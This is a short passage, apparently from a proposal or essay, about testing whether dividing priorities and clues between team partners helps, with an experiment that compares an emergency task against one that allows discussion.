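The division would be wrong, at least for that task, if teams with different priorities did as well as teams with the same priorities, or if teams with identical clues did better than teams with different clues despite having half as much evidence between them. The second result is more likely when the partners have no time to ask questions, because evidence that only one of them holds may reach the other too late to use. The experiment should therefore include both an emergency and a task that allows them to stop and talk.
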